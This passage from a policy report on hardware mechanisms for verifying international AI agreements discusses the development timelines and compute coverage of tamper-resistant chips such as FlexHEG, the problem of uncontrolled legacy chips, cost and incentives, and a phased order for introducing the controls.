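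*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, an article from a forecasting blog, reads the CNAS report differently and estimates that developing full tamper-proofing alone would take 4 to 8 years. If that is right, the 18-month figure probably applies only to weaker protection.

Other estimates are shorter, partly because they measure different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists mechanisms that require work long before anyone uses them and estimates the lead time for each route.

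| Route | Estimated time | What the estimate includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Months | A basic version without strong security | *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* |
| Secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years | Preparation before use | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
| New, more secure chips | 2 to 5 years | Preparation, and time for the new chips to spread through the world's stock | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
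| FlexHEG built into new chips | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Redesign, and time for older chips to drop out of frontier development | Petrie and Aarne |
| Least mature mechanisms | 5.5 to 8 years | Development and wide deployment | Ansari |

Petrie and Aarne's range is the sum of two parts. They guess that changing all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data, for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. The second part has better support, because Epoch AI found that five recent chip designs were last used to train a frontier model a median of 3.9 years after release, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years.

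All these periods count from the start of serious work, and there is little sign that chip companies have begun. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, FlexHEG projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month, but by early 2026 no FlexHEG project was active. A few startups are still working on parts of the problem, including Tamper Sec, which is developing physical protection for existing servers.

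If full development began in January 2027, Ansari's figures would put wide deployment between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. It might become too late to impose the mechanisms if chip manufacturing spreads to more countries or developers learn to train frontier models on scattered chips. Ansari estimates that this could happen in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. Although these dates are judgements, they leave little room for delay.

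*Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic view of timing because its proposals rely less on new AI chips. It finds that existing hardware is enough to verify some agreements. The purpose-built data-centre devices it describes are closer to the 1-to-3-year route than to redesigning every accelerator.

### An illustration of coverage

A simple calculation shows how quickly controlled chips could become the majority. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that from a certain day every new AI chip has the mechanism, no older chip does, and nobody retires any chips. If the total stock of computing power grows by a factor of g each year, the controlled share after t years is:

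share = 1 − 1 / g^t

In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The table uses that rate, then shows the results if growth is slower or if a tenth of new capacity lacks the mechanism.

| Years after the start | Growth of 2.6 times a year | Growth of 1.5 times a year | Growth of 2.6 times, with 10% of new capacity uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 33% | 55% |
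| 2 | 85% | 56% | 77% |
| 3 | 94% | 70% | 85% |
| 4 | 98% | 80% | 88% |

The first column fits Epoch AI's observation that, at recent growth rates, the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of all AI computing power even if chips never wore out. But growth could slow. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant. Petrie and Aarne doubt that such growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

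A large amount of computing power can also remain uncontrolled even when the controlled percentage is high. In the first column, the old chips fall to 2% of the total after four years, but all of them still exist. The world total of 20.2 million chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten take from Epoch AI's data, would fill about 2,000 clusters of 10,000 chips each. If the chips were as fast as H100s, each cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

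Delay makes this much worse, because the stock of uncontrolled chips keeps growing until the first controlled chip goes on sale. If it grows 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 4 times today's total after 18 months of development and about 46 times after 4 years. Introducing a modest mechanism early could therefore matter more than taking longer to develop a better one.

### What stays outside

Older chips may remain useful for longer than their age suggests. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, or roughly half over the period. Most of the saving must have come from other sources, including smaller models and better software, which can also be used on older chips.

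*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* lists several ways to deal with existing chips, from updating or retrofitting them to scrapping them all. Retrofitting could begin with very few owners, since Epoch AI estimates that five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. But Epoch AI also reports that much of that computing power goes to users other than the leading AI developers, so a programme limited to those developers would miss many of the chips. Petrie and colleagues would start with the frontier developers' data centres and soon add others, in case a developer ran a secret project elsewhere.

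*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that countries gather their existing AI chips at declared sites, where inspectors could monitor them without altering the hardware. According to the draft, this should be straightforward to verify for large data centres, which intelligence agencies probably already know about. The START I nuclear treaty is a precedent for heavy inspection at the start of an agreement, with hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years. Under the draft, hardware mechanisms could come later and let chips leave the central sites.

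Chips from manufacturers that refuse to take part are a smaller group today, but they would probably belong to the states that other countries most want to check. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. It also estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. China's share could rise if its chip industry catches up. Petrie and colleagues warn that any state able to make advanced chips could gradually leave an agreement by producing chips without the mechanism.

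Small clusters are hard to cover at any stage. Koopmanschap and Barten note that equipment equal to 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container and needs only ordinary air conditioning. The draft treaty would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s, far below the size that outsiders can find reliably. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could probably govern only the most computation-intensive AI, and they leave smaller threats to conventional intelligence work.

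### Cost and incentives

The more developers want the controls, the more extra cost they would accept. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would tolerate an extra 1% to 2%, rising to 20% if leaders strongly support the scheme. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100 million to $2 billion. The hardware could cost more or less than developers would tolerate. Ansari's readiness ratings don't cover cost.

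Someone also has to pay for development. Better protection against theft of model weights would give AI companies a commercial reason to buy tamper-resistant hardware, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* argues that this demand is probably too weak, since chip companies would otherwise have invested more. CNAS proposes that the US government promise chip companies access to certain export markets if they build a specified set of security features. The promise would be valuable to companies that have lost sales because of export controls, and would cost no public money.

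Petrie and colleagues suggest creating demand through government purchasing and security standards for data centres. The Chip Security Act would do less to encourage new hardware, because its June version rules out requiring physical changes to chips.

### Which controls could come first

Ansari recommends introducing the controls in three layers. Countries would start with domestic rules that rely on existing tools, then add bilateral agreements that use location checks and export controls, and leave a multilateral treaty until the harder mechanisms were ready. Ansari also warns against laws that assume those mechanisms already exist, because nobody could enforce such laws.

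Petrie and colleagues describe a similar path for the hardware. The first systems would combine existing confidential computing with a custom network card, protected by locks, seals and cameras. Governments could then require these systems in some exported data centres, which would expose faults before anything important depended on the systems. If a serious incident later persuaded the major powers to cooperate, they could use the systems as a stopgap while jointly designing better ones. An obvious weakness is that one country would have made the chips without international oversight.

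CNAS argues for adding security features to chips before there is an agreement to enforce. Governments could leave the features unused until they are needed, then respond quickly. This would avoid building up another large stock of uncontrolled chips. But importing countries would have to accept chips with a dormant control, and China's reaction to the H20 suggests that some would refuse.

*Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* estimates that retrofitted, tamper-evident hardware with occasional inspections could be in wide use between about 2029 and 2033, and tamper-proof hardware between 2032 and 2037. These dates assume generous funding and willing chip companies, and the article describes them as feasible rather than likely. It warns that developers could build highly dangerous AI before tamper-proof hardware is in place, so it favours introducing tamper-evident hardware first.
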